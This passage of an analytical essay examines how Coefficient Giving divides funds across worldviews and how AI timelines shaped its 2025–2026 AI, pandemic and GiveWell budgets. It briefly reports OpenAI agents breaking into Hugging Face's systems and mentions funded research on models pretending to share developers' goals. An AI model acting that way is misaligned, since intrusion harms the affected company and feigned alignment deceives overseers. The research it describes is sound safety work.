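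However, one benefit the restatement lists for diversifying is the freedom to redirect money when new evidence arrives. Together, the two passages suggest that Coefficient Giving uses values to choose which worldviews get a budget, but can still change a budget's size in response to evidence. That is a sensible policy, though it did not describe the policy that way.

A deeper objection is that incommensurability supports only some of the boundaries. It supports the division between people who give moral weight to animals and people who don't. It also supports a separate category for catastrophic risk if that worldview is long-termist, but the foundation had dropped the long-termist label partly because the danger might be near. A person who wants only to help living humans could back bed nets, vaccine research or AI safety, depending on the facts. They need to estimate the value of all three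 on a common scale, and have no philosophical reason to fund them all.

Coefficient Giving can reply, as it did in 2018, that methods may be as hard to compare as values. It also described its worldviews as differing in the evidence they rely on and their expected time to results. The reply justifies giving health work some protection from forecasts, but it does not justify protecting a particular forecast.

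Overlap between the worldviews also complicates the shares. The 2018 proposal to divide money by credence treated worldviews as alternatives whose credences added up to 100 per cent. Someone can now be 80 per cent confident in the case for measurable health gains and 70 per cent confident in the case for preventing catastrophes, since both may be right. Those figures add up to 150 per cent, so they can't serve directly as budget shares. Coefficient Giving could scale them down to 100, but the result would depend on how it drew the categories. Splitting science off from health, for example, could increase their combined share without any change in belief.

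Describing catastrophic risks as "low-probability" is also hard to reconcile with estimates from the foundation's own staff. The judges of its 2023 contest put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5 to 50 per cent if AGI arrived by 2070. The phrase fits a rare natural pandemic much better, and it makes this worldview seem more focused on unlikely events than it needs to be.

Critics had complained about unexplained funding shares before the restatement. The essay *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare* calculated that animals had received an average of 17 per cent of near-termist funding a year. It objected that Open Philanthropy had paid for research on animals' moral weight to inform its funding decisions, yet its 2023 plans showed no sign of a response. A reader of Berger's 2024 review asked him at least to explain the division between human and animal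 work. The restatement treats animal welfare as a separate worldview, but still gives no figure that anyone could check against research on moral weight or AI.

### Funds that donors can choose

When Open Philanthropy was renamed Coefficient Giving, every programme became a fund that outside donors could support. Two funds already worked this way. Twelve partners had committed over $125 million to one for reducing lead poisoning, and the other had $120 million for economic growth and scientific progress. Coefficient Giving invited donors who wanted to give more than $250,000 a year to get in touch, whereas in March 2025 it had typically advised people giving $1 million or more.

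Donors who choose a fund decide for themselves how to divide their money between worldviews. Someone convinced that transformative AI is three years away can put everything into the Navigating Transformative AI Fund without having to persuade sceptical staff. Coefficient Giving acknowledged that partners' choices might differ from what it considered optimal and wrote that it was comfortable with that. Worldview diversification is now advice for donors who ask how to spread very large sums, above all Good Ventures. The restatement suggests that smaller donors, or those with strong convictions, may reasonably concentrate on one area.

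The funds are also narrower than the worldviews. In 2021 Cotra treated AI and pandemics as competitors for one long-termist budget, but an outside donor can now give to either one alone. The funds don't always match the staff teams. The capacity-building team kept its members and its work, but its grants now come partly from the AI fund and partly from a fund for other work on catastrophic risks.

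An outside donor's control over how much each cause receives depends on how Good Ventures responds. Suppose Good Ventures gives $100 million each to AI and health, and considers equal totals best. An outsider then adds $20 million to the AI fund. If Good Ventures changes nothing, AI ends up with $120 million and health with $100 million. If it restores the balance by giving $90 million to AI and $110 million to health, each cause ends up with $110 million, and half of the outsider's gift has in effect gone to health.

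In March 2025, Berger wrote that treating donors' money as interchangeable would do them a disservice, but that Open Philanthropy had no clear principles for handling the problem beyond being open about it. Leaving Good Ventures' grants unchanged respects the outside donor's judgement about AI timing, but adjusting them does more good by Good Ventures' own estimate. No rule can fully satisfy both aims while the two donors disagree.

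The funds also make the division harder to study from outside. Berger had already warned that the public grants database generally left out money from other donors. Coefficient Giving wrote that each fund now has its own page of featured grants instead of one shared database.

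## AI grants under shorter timelines, 2025 and 2026

Berger admitted in March 2025 that spending on technical AI safety had been too slow. That spending soon grew very quickly. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025. Shorter AI timelines were one cause, but the organisation also expected much more money to become available and was speeding up in nearly every field.

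### Yearly giving since 2021

No single published series covers these years, so the table combines figures from annual reviews and later announcements. Amounts are in millions of dollars. A dash means that no known public document gives a figure.

| Year | Total | AI | Pandemic preparedness | Other catastrophic risks | Global health and wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 400 | – | – | – | 300 set aside for GiveWell's charities |
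| 2022 | over 650 | about 25 (technical safety only) | – | – | 350 set aside for GiveWell's charities |
| 2023 | over 750 | about 25 by October (technical safety only) | – | – | at least 129 |
| 2024 | over 640 | 168 | 30 | – | at least 87 |
| 2025 | over 1,000 | 351 | 65 | – | – |
| 2026, committed so far | – | at least 352 | over 150 | – | – |
| 2026, planned or forecast | about 2,000 | over 1,000 | over 100 | – | 1,000 for GiveWell's charities |

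The totals for 2021 and 2022 come from Berger's May 2023 review, and the 2024 total comes from Open Philanthropy's *Press Kit*. The forecast of $2 billion for 2026 comes from *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), an interview with Berger. That forecast looks too low because AI and GiveWell's charities account for all of it, and pandemic work adds at least $150 million before any money for animals, science or economic growth. Berger also told Smith in late August that the organisation had already spent more than twice as much as last year, though he may have meant the same months of last year.

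Before 2024, the AI column shows Cotra's estimates for technical safety research alone. From 2024 on, it also covers security and fieldbuilding, which includes training and recruiting people. Most of the apparent jump from $25 million to $168 million therefore comes from counting more kinds of work. Technical safety grants alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter. Oehlsen's description of the broader figures does not mention AI policy, so it is unclear whether they include it. The AI column probably also includes some money once counted under "other catastrophic risks", because the capacity-building team now draws partly on the AI fund.

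The health column has even more gaps. It includes only money for GiveWell's recommendations, and an allocation in one year may pay for grants in the next. In 2022, for example, the organisation made a $48.8 million grant for clean water from its 2021 allocation. The old grants database is too incomplete to fill these gaps reliably.

Large commitments also cover several years. In 2026 the research group Epoch AI received a renewal of $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year. If the whole sum counts towards 2026, that year's total includes money for Epoch AI to spend in later years.

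Even so, AI's share of the total grew from about 26 per cent in 2024 to about 35 per cent in 2025. In March 2024 the organisation had planned to roughly double its spending on catastrophic risks over a few years, but AI and pandemic grants together more than doubled in one year, from $198 million in 2024 to $416 million in 2025. Berger had also expected to revisit the division between health and catastrophic risks before the end of 2026. No known public document reports the result.

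### From open calls to recruiting founders

Part of the growth in 2025 came from an open call for proposals in technical AI safety research. Coefficient Giving issued the call early that year and expected to spend roughly $40 million on the proposals over five months. The call covered 21 research areas, and grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants first sent a 300-word outline, which staff aimed to answer within two weeks.

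Staff considered the possibility that AI systems could automate most knowledge workers' tasks within a few years, and that people would need ways to keep them under control. They also considered a situation in which AI went far beyond human ability and many of those methods stopped working. Staff were especially interested in eight areas, mostly tests of existing language models, such as experiments on whether a model pretends to share its developers' goals. They set a higher standard for three others, including entirely new ways to make superintelligent systems safe.

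Staff warned that their choices leaned towards subjects their evaluators knew. The list is therefore weak evidence about the staff's timelines, even though it might seem to favour research that would produce results soon.

Applications closed on 15 April 2025. The form stayed open until 15 July, mainly for applicants whom staff had asked to revise their outlines, and by then most staff had moved on to later stages of the project. There is no evidence that a changed forecast caused the closure. The call helped the technical team make more than 200 grants that year. The team had told job applicants to expect over $130 million in grants in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving, and the team exceeded that figure by more than $20 million.

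Shorter timelines did contribute to closing a different call for proposals. The AI governance team opened it in 2024 and hoped to keep it open indefinitely, but closed it on 25 January 2026. Coefficient Giving explained that staff would spend more of their time finding and filling critical gaps themselves. That spring, staff wrote that they had made this shift as their AI timelines shortened.

Filling a gap can mean deciding that an organisation should exist, finding someone to found it and helping that person start. The head of the governance team was already looking for recruiters to do this in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, before the form closed. By late 2026 the wider organisation had a programme for this, Project Tailwind, which looks for potential founders, including people at leading AI companies.

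New organisations take time to become useful, however. Berger wrote in the March letter for Coefficient Giving that creating them takes far more work per dollar at first but can increase the field's later capacity. He preferred this longer-term growth to raising AI grants in 2026 if the two conflicted, and warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. Some teams would concentrate on organisations that could grow substantially in 2027 and 2028. That is a good plan if transformative AI arrives in 2032, but much of the benefit would come too late if it arrives in 2027.

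The warning was out of date within months. In May, staff expected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026, plus more from other donors. Coefficient Giving gave about the same figure for AI and pandemics together in a job advert. Oehlsen later forecast over $1 billion for AI alone.

Faster approvals made this possible. According to Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after first speaking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, staff approved $10 million for him to start an institute. They also gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. That grant is larger than the technical safety programme's total for 2025.

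### The Short Timelines Special Projects team

Zabel launched this team in 2025 after several years in charge of capacity building. According to her Coefficient Giving staff profile, the team finds and carries out new initiatives that she thinks will be especially helpful if transformative AI comes soon. A Coefficient Giving job advert adds the condition that other teams are not already covering the work sufficiently.

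The second condition makes it easier to justify such a team. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary AI grant does 50 units of good no matter when transformative AI arrives. A special project does 100 units if transformative AI arrives within three years and 10 if it does not. The special project is better only if the chance of arrival within three years is above 44 per cent. But if nobody else is working on the problem, the special project might do 300 units in the short-timeline case instead of 100. It would then be better at any chance above 14 per cent, so staff can support the team without thinking short timelines are likely.

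Cotra had started similar planning in 2024, when she moved away from managing technical safety grants, but she left the organisation in 2025. In March 2026 Zabel was still building her team and deciding which projects to pursue. The team's chief of staff, Moritz von Knebel, joined that May, according to Coefficient Giving's *Moritz von Knebel*. The team has also advertised for senior researchers. No known public document gives its budget or lists its grants, so outsiders cannot tell what share of the AI money it controls.

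The team looks like a strategy within AI work, not a share of the budget protected for people who expect short timelines. It belongs to the same AI programme as the technical, governance and capacity-building teams, and the executives who oversee all of them set the overall strategy. Its remit depends on what other teams have left undone. Oehlsen described it as complementing AI teams that "hedge across different possible timelines". Berger presented the work as preparation for responding faster if timelines proved short. A funder could want that even if none of its staff firmly believed timelines were short.

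Still, the arrangement lets Zabel's staff work on projects for the next few years without having to persuade the technical or governance team to give up other work. Since staff time has often limited AI grants more than money has, this may be worth as much as a small guaranteed budget. It goes further than anything Cotra described in 2021, when there were no firm divisions between short and long timelines. But no known public document guarantees the team any money if opinion swings back towards later dates.

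### Provision for longer timelines

The organisation has no known team that does the opposite and looks for projects that would be especially valuable if transformative AI took decades. It prepares for that case mainly through its other AI teams, which spread their work across possible arrival dates. Oehlsen also wanted to leave room for neglected priorities that take a long time.

Caleb Watney's new AI policy team may also help. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney argued against imagining one moment when transformative AI arrives and one solution to prepare for it, such as a treaty or a technical breakthrough. He wants to strengthen the institutions that will manage the transition because he thinks it will require many decisions. Better institutions could be useful for a long time, but his argument does not depend on the transition coming late.

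One reason to treat short and long timelines differently is that long timelines give a funder time to find out which projects work and correct its mistakes, while short ones may not. But some work meant for long timelines has to start early, and a team under pressure to act quickly may keep postponing it.

Long timelines would also make the present rate of spending expensive. If transformative AI took another 20 years, AI grants of $1 billion a year would cost $20 billion. Good Ventures might not be able to afford that alongside its other causes, and groups that had expanded expecting continued support could face sharp cuts. Reliable new donors would reduce this risk.

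### Why the grants grew

AI commitments will roughly triple between 2025 and 2026 if the forecast is right. A funder that spreads its capital evenly over the years left before transformative AI, as in the earlier invented example, would triple its annual spending if its capital tripled, if the years left fell from 15 to 5, or if its capital rose by half and the years left halved. An outsider who sees only the spending cannot tell which of these happened. The arithmetic also leaves out the number of good projects and the staff needed to assess them.

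Growth across different causes is the best evidence that AI grants rose because there was more money to give. Between 2024 and 2026, AI commitments grew about sixfold on the latest forecast, pandemic commitments grew at least fivefold, and the money for GiveWell's charities grew even faster. If shorter timelines had been the only cause, AI commitments should have grown faster than the others. Shorter timelines may have affected pandemic work too, since Coefficient Giving named viruses engineered with AI tools as one of the dangers in its call for pandemic proposals.

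The expected money would come largely from AI company shareholders. Smith cited an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that Anthropic and OpenAI's planned stock market listings would create about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Giving away a tenth of that each year would add about $37 billion to annual American philanthropy.

Such money can affect grants before it arrives, because a funder that expects others to support the best projects of 2028 has less reason to save for them. Oehlsen also wanted grantees to grow before the money came. The organisation seems to have become less selective in at least one area. According to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion*, an online commentary, it halved its minimum standard for global health grants in 2026. No known document gives a comparable figure for AI.

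The explanation that there were more fundable projects fits 2025 best. More capable AI had made safety experiments more productive. According to Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter, by early 2025 the technical programme no longer lacked useful lines of research, but it was short of money and skilled people. The results of the open call fit that account.

The supply of projects probably did not grow fast enough to explain the 2026 commitments as well. In 2024 Berger estimated that the number of catastrophic-risk projects above the minimum standard had been increasing by about 50 per cent a year. If AI commitments had grown at that rate from $168 million, they would have reached $252 million in 2025 and $378 million in 2026. Actual commitments were $351 million in 2025 and should exceed $1 billion in 2026. The comparison is rough because projects can also become larger.

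The funder's staff also increased demand for grants by encouraging strong grantees to propose bigger budgets, including more computing power and higher salaries to compete with AI companies. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, received about $36.6 million in November 2025. In 2026 staff recommended more than $70 million for it over two years. The extra money will pay partly for more research and partly for higher pay for the same work.

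The organisation grew from just over 100 people to nearly 150 during 2024, according to Berger, and planned about 70 hires for 2026. Grants grew much faster than staff, so each grantmaker now handles far more money. Larger grants and quicker approvals must explain much of the difference. Most of the organisation's catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million date from 2026.

Oehlsen still considered staff time the main limit on impact. In the spring, staff had said that hiring one fewer grantmaker usually left millions of dollars unspent for another year. A critic replied that several well-known safety groups could each use another $10 million immediately. Staff answered that some groups wanted other donors, some extra work fell below the minimum standard, and other requests were waiting for investigation. Only the last reason reflects a shortage of staff, so hiring would not have released all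 the unspent money.

Shorter timelines were the first reason Oehlsen gave for why the AI work was urgent. She said her own timelines had shortened because of rapid progress, AI agents that write software, AI companies' revenue growth and her daily use of the technology. Berger had written in March that people with short timelines had predicted events much more accurately than he had. For several years he had half expected progress to slow, and each time it had not. He added that leaders and AI team heads had recently paid more attention to the possibility of short timelines.

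These statements are good evidence that timelines affected the decisions, because they came from the people in charge while the grants were being made. They don't show how large the effect was. Neither Berger nor Oehlsen published a probability for any date or said what the AI budget would have been with longer timelines. Oehlsen also thought that most of the work would be worthwhile even if timelines were longer.

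The main reason for faster spending probably changed between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 the technical programme was largely catching up on opportunities that Berger thought it should have funded earlier. In 2026 shorter timelines and expected wealth both encouraged faster spending, and progress in AI contributed to both. A new model can shorten forecasts and raise an AI company's value on the same day, so even the funder may not know how much of the faster spending came from timelines and how much from expected wealth.

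### Dependence on one funder

As the budget grows, more of the field depends on one organisation's view of AI timelines. Some advisers to donors argue that this is dangerous even if its staff are excellent. A single grantmaker's decision can determine whether a group survives, and applicants start to plan around that person's views. If the organisation has misjudged when transformative AI will arrive, it may push dozens of groups into the same mistake. The advisers would like new AI wealth to build several funders of similar size instead of doubling the size of this one.

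Dividing the money also has drawbacks. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, and new funders might hire them away from existing ones. Having more independent funders also makes it more likely that one of them will approve a harmful project. These are good arguments against having dozens of large funders, but weaker ones against having four or five that share information.

Coefficient Giving has responded by bringing in other donors, who supplied about 15 per cent of its funds in 2024 and about a fifth in 2025. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she hoped a much larger community of donors would share the work in five or ten years. More donors make grantees less dependent on one fortune, but they do little to diversify judgement when the same staff recommend the grants. The OpenAI Foundation could diversify it more, since it chooses its own grants and plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. But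 it has its own conflict of interest when a grant would pay for scrutiny of OpenAI.

The new money may also make groups that examine AI companies dependent on the value of those companies' shares, as TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* pointed out. In 2026, Redwood Research helped investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If AI shares fell sharply, the budget for such work could shrink when it was most needed.

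The harm from a fall in AI shares would depend on its cause. If AI progress had stalled, timelines would lengthen and the field could manage with less money for a while. If investors had lost confidence after a serious accident, or competition had wiped out profits, progress might continue and the danger would remain. Berger told Smith that his organisation was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Most of its money still comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, which gives it some protection from such a fall.

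## AI timing in the global health and animal welfare budgets

Shorter AI timelines are an obvious reason to spend more on AI safety, but it is less obvious that they should change spending on bed nets or hen welfare. For years, Open Philanthropy's public reasoning about health and farm animals hardly mentioned timelines. In July 2026, however, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's charities from $175 million to $1 billion and named progress in AI as one of its reasons.

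### The 50-year limit

Near-termists need a rule for which future benefits to count. In its 2018 update, Open Philanthropy suggested counting the good that someone could in principle observe within about 50 years. It added in a footnote that this rule might exclude gains that depend on radical changes in society, such as help for a huge number of people who would exist only if the population far exceeded projections.

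The footnote let staff leave out any extra good a health grant might do in a world transformed by AI, but it did not cover the opposite case, in which AI makes benefits that staff have already counted irrelevant. A programme that would raise incomes in 2050 could get full credit even from someone who expected transformative AI by 2040. Open Philanthropy didn't forbid AI forecasts in health estimates, but its rule gave staff no reason to use them.

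Staff would apply a stricter rule to the "straightforward charity" bucket, which paid for GiveWell's recommendations, judging its grants by estimates that avoided "highly exotic or speculative claims". In 2018, most people would have considered a predicted date for transformative AI to be such a claim. Deena Mousa, who helps choose causes for the health side, acknowledged in June 2026 that global health philanthropy had "historically assumed relative continuity with the past".

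That assumption can change which programme looks best. Suppose a programme produces one unit of benefit a year for 40 years, and there is a 50 per cent chance that AI makes the benefits irrelevant after year 10. The expected total is

10 + (0.5 × 30) = 25

units instead of 40. A programme whose benefits all come within ten years loses nothing. If it produces 30 units, it starts out worse than the long programme and ends up better. The two tie when the chance is one in three, so a funder could prefer the quick programme while still thinking that AI will probably not disrupt the slow one.

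### AI in GiveWell's discount rate

The simplest way to make such an adjustment is through a discount rate, which lowers the value of a benefit by a fixed percentage for every year it lies in the future. A 2022 critique, *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, examined the 4 per cent rate that GiveWell was using. It had three parts:

- 1.7 points because people will probably be richer later, so extra income will matter less to them
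- 0.9 points for benefits such as better nutrition, which compound over time
- 1.4 points for the chance that a major event stops the expected benefits from happening

GiveWell's examples of major events included catastrophes and changes in economic structure, so the 1.4 points may have covered AI to some extent. But a yearly chance of 1.4 per cent adds up to only about 22 per cent over 18 years, whereas Cotra had just given transformative AI alone a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2040.

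Cotra's forecast implies a 3.8 per cent chance each year if spread evenly over those 18 years. A survey of AI researchers with a median date of 2059 implies 1.9 per cent. For Cotra's forecast, the critique tested a total discount rate of 7 per cent, which cut the estimated value of deworming charities by about 45 per cent. For the survey, it tested a rate of 5 per cent, which cut the value by 19 per cent.

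Deworming is unusually sensitive to the discount rate because GiveWell's estimate depends on treated children earning more as adults. A benefit that starts eight years after treatment and lasts for 40 years loses about 46 per cent of its value when the rate rises from 4 to 7 per cent. A benefit spread over the first ten years loses only about 13 per cent. Sanjay Joshi, of the research group SoGive, tentatively proposed raising the rate from 4 to 4.8 per cent, mainly to account for catastrophic risks. That would lower the deworming estimate by about 15 per cent.

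In the comments on the 2022 critique, readers pointed out that AI might take years to affect the poorest countries, so discounting by the full chance of its arrival would be too much. They added that extra income matters less to someone whom AI has made rich, but a child saved from malaria might live longer and better because of AI. Suppose the child would otherwise gain 50 healthy years. A 10 per cent chance that an AI catastrophe kills everyone after ten years lowers the expected gain to 46 years. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that AI adds 30 healthy years to the child's life, the expected gain rises to 52. Applying one higher discount rate to everything would miss this difference between income and lives. Short timelines may be a good reason to prefer nets to deworming without being a reason to value health work less overall.

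No known public document shows that GiveWell changed its rate because of AI, or that Open Philanthropy put a probability of transformative AI into a health estimate. When Open Philanthropy revised its framework for comparing health and income in November 2021, it doubled the value it put on a year of healthy life, to $100,000, but announced no adjustment for AI.

Coefficient Giving's June 2026 call for proposals, *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI*, is the best evidence that the question was still open. It acknowledged that the vast majority of the organisation's work on health, science and growth was not focused on the possibility of transformative AI. One of the projects the organisation hoped to fund, for less than $100,000, was research into how transformative AI should change cost-effectiveness estimates, which suggests that it had not yet settled on a method.

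### The GiveWell allocation from 2021 to 2026

Open Philanthropy's budget for GiveWell's recommendations has changed more than almost any of its other budgets, and the organisation has publicly explained each change. Under a minimum standard of 1,000x, every dollar must do at least as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

| Announced | Commitment | Minimum standard | AI named as a reason |
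|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | $300 million, with $500 million a year planned for 2022 and 2023 | about 1,000x | No |
| July 2022 | $350 million | 1,100x to 1,200x | No |
| October 2023 | $300 million over three years | just over 2,000x | No |
| December 2025 | $175 million for 2026 | about 2,000x | No |
| July 2026 | $1 billion for 2026 | about 1,000x | Yes, as a secondary factor |

Karnofsky (2018), in *2018 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, used the 10 per cent share for straightforward charity to arrive at an allocation of $64 million. The allocation had reached $100 million by 2020. Berger (2021), in *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, tripled it because GiveWell had found many more good projects and Open Philanthropy expected to have more money. He also put more weight on saving lives relative to raising incomes.

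After the stock market fell, Berger and Favaloro (2022) reported in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommended Charities in 2022* that available assets had dropped by about 40 per cent in half a year. They cut the planned $500 million by only 30 per cent because GiveWell was on track to find at least $600 million worth of strong projects, instead of the $430 million they had expected.

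A rough simulation had suggested that Open Philanthropy should spend 8 to 10 per cent of its remaining global health money each year. Under the standard Karnofsky set a few months later, the long-term bucket started at about 4 per cent a year. Open Philanthropy therefore planned to spend its health money about twice as fast as the money meant for AI, the reverse of what one would expect from AI timelines alone. Health funders have a separate reason to hurry, because the best opportunities tend to disappear as poor countries grow richer.

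In *Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations for the Next Few Years*, Berger and Oehlsen (2023) returned the commitment to $100 million a year. Assets were still down by a third from the end of 2021, and newer health programmes were finding projects that did more good per dollar. Open Philanthropy was also reconsidering how to divide its funding between health and catastrophic risks, and health would get less than its staff had expected. Berger and Oehlsen attributed this partly to better opportunities for reducing catastrophic risks and partly to "events in the world", which they did not specify.

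AI was probably one of those events. When Berger explained the same review five months later, he listed progress in AI among the reasons to expand spending on catastrophic risks. This is the closest the public record comes to showing that beliefs about AI moved money out of the health budget. Nobody said how much money those beliefs moved, and Berger cited progress and opportunities without giving a date for transformative AI.

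The cut greatly reduced GiveWell's funding. GiveWell reported that it raised $355 million in 2023, down from $603 million in 2022, even though donors other than Open Philanthropy gave about $255 million, slightly more than the year before.

Small changes of mind can cause large swings like this. Berger and Favaloro illustrated this with two hypothetical malaria charities. For one that distributes nets, the first $10 million might achieve 1,100x and the next $10 million 1,000x. For one that researches new treatments, the figures might be 2,000x and 500x, because it would soon run out of specialists to hire. If the standard rises from 950x to 1,050x, the net charity loses half its money and the research charity loses nothing. GiveWell's charities are mostly like the net charity, so their funding responds strongly to any change in the standard, whether the cause is the stock market or a new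 belief about AI.

Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) again gave mainly financial reasons. Good Ventures' assets had risen by about 50 per cent since the end of 2023, and it wanted to give faster. Staff had also changed how they converted GiveWell's estimates into their own units, which made GiveWell's recommendations look 44 per cent better.

Seven months later the commitment was almost six times as large. Coefficient Giving called this a one-off surge and gave expected future funding as its first reason. Its second was that if AI made people rich, they would need less aid later. By that argument, the case for spending sooner is stronger if transformative AI is more likely or expected earlier.

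Suppose a funder can spend a dollar on health now or invest it for ten years at 5 per cent, after which it will be worth $1.63. There is a 25 per cent chance that by then AI has enriched the recipients so much that a dollar does only a fifth as much good. The saved dollar is worth

1.63 × (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2) = 1.30

in today's terms, so it is better to wait. If the chance is 50 per cent, the saved dollar is worth only 0.98, and spending now is slightly better. This reasoning changes when the health money goes out, but it does not give health a larger or smaller share of the foundation's capital.

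Coefficient Giving did not say how much of the extra $825 million was due to AI, and it had other reasons for making the increase so large. By its own conversion, the new 1,000x standard equals about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark, the good done by giving cash to very poor people. GiveWell had lowered its standard only from 8 to 6 times that benchmark. GiveWell's weakest grants would therefore still be better than Coefficient Giving's weakest, so moving money to GiveWell would do more good even if transformative AI never came.

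GiveWell was also ready for more money. It reported in *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) that its research team had grown from 38 to 79 people in two years and that it might make about $1 billion in grants in 2026. It attributed its growth to the larger team, bigger grants, cuts in foreign aid and the lower standard, and did not mention AI.

In September, Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) attributed the wider surge in health spending entirely to expected future funding and the time organisations need to grow. It also offered up to three years of support for new funds that could absorb at least $100 million from other donors over the next several years. Someone who expected transformative AI to remove most of the need for aid by 2030 would have little reason to build such funds. AI timelines probably made the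 July decision easier, but the evidence suggests that Coefficient Giving would have raised the budget a great deal anyway.

The grants are hard to interpret. In August, Coefficient Giving announced its largest grant ever, $276 million awarded jointly with GiveWell for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Nets start protecting children as soon as families hang them up, which would appeal to a donor with short timelines, but they are also one of the easiest ways to spend a large sum well, whatever the donor's timelines.

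### Farm animals, science and growth

For farm animals, even the direction of the adjustment is uncertain. In *What Could AI Mean for Animals?* (2023), Lewis Bollard, who runs the farm animal programme, was pessimistic about AI's near-term effects and a bit more optimistic about the longer run. Optimists hope that AI will produce cheap meat substitutes and enough wealth and moral progress to end factory farming, while pessimists fear that it will lock in people's present indifference to farm animals.

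Slow reforms lose much of their value if factory farming is about to end anyway, but if AI is about to make today's attitudes permanent, changing them becomes urgent. Bollard used neither argument to justify a budget, and Open Philanthropy added a note that his newsletter was unrelated to its work on AI risk.

In a March 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving, Berger estimated that reforms already won would improve the lives of another 10 billion animals over ten years if they stayed in place. If those gains come evenly and AI ends factory farming after five years, the reforms should be credited with helping about 5 billion. The essay *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* suggests that advocates could focus on immediate results rather than those five or more years away, or try to make AI systems care more about animals. No known public document shows that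 Coefficient Giving has changed its animal budget for such reasons.

Staff have discussed AI more openly in connection with science. In 2025 Open Philanthropy advertised a four-and-a-half-hour podcast episode on how AI could speed up medicine. Jacob Trefethen, one of its programme directors, co-hosted the episode. The June 2026 call suggested that AI might greatly speed up drug design but do much less for laboratory work, clinical trials, approval and manufacturing.

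Suppose a new treatment takes 5 years to design and 10 years to test and approve. If AI makes design ten times as fast, the total falls from 15 years to 10.5. Nearly all the remaining delay is in testing and approval, so a grant that speeds up trials becomes more valuable relative to one that speeds up design.

The call described two possible futures for economic growth. AI might create so much wealth that ending poverty became technically possible, with distribution as the main obstacle. Or it might automate call centres and outsourced software work, removing one way that poor countries have grown richer. Coefficient Giving planned to spend $10 million to $30 million in total, hedging across such outcomes. That was at most 3 per cent of the sum it committed to GiveWell a month later.

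### Whether these budgets should respond more

Taken literally, the near-termist rule is a good reason to pay more attention to AI. It counts the good someone could observe within 50 years, and Coefficient Giving now thinks AI may become transformative in the coming years. Near-termism in 2018 mainly reflected suspicion of speculation about the distant future. A forecast about AI in 2032 may be wrong, but many of today's health grants should still be producing benefits then. Ignoring such a forecast makes an estimate of a grant's benefits less accurate by near-termist standards, especially for deworming and early medical research.

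One reply is that part of the giving should not depend on speculative forecasts. Berger and Otis Reid, the two people in charge of the health budget, disagree about this. Berger thinks GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants add a little worldview diversification that the cost-effectiveness figures don't include. Reid thinks the figures already include it. Berger's view is a reasonable argument for a minimum budget for such grants, but a weak one for the present budget. In December 2025 GiveWell's share was a little over 10 per cent of planned giving, close to the old rule. The $1 billion could be nearly half of the $2 billion that Berger forecast for 2026. Diversification also gives no reason to ignore AI when choosing between two health programmes within the same budget.

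Another reply is that the forecasts could be wrong. Assigning a probability to AI's arrival already allows for it coming late, as in the example where the 40-year programme kept 25 of its 40 units. Mistakes about how AI will change the need for aid are harder to allow for. In the discussion *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, one participant argued that AI might put billions of people out of work while making investments more profitable, so a donor who saved would have more to give when people needed it more. Farm animals might still need help too. If AI doubled the good a dollar could do, instead of cutting it to a fifth, the saved dollar in the earlier example would be worth 2.44 at the same 50 per cent chance. Two funders with the same timelines could therefore reasonably differ on whether to spend quickly or save.

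Someone who expects transformative AI within five years has a reason to look for quicker health programmes, but may have a much stronger reason to move the money to AI safety. Fixed buckets rule out that transfer, whereas using a common estimate might require it. Coefficient Giving has faced less pressure to choose because nearly every fund has a larger budget in 2026, though Berger acknowledged in March that some decisions between worldviews were still zero-sum.
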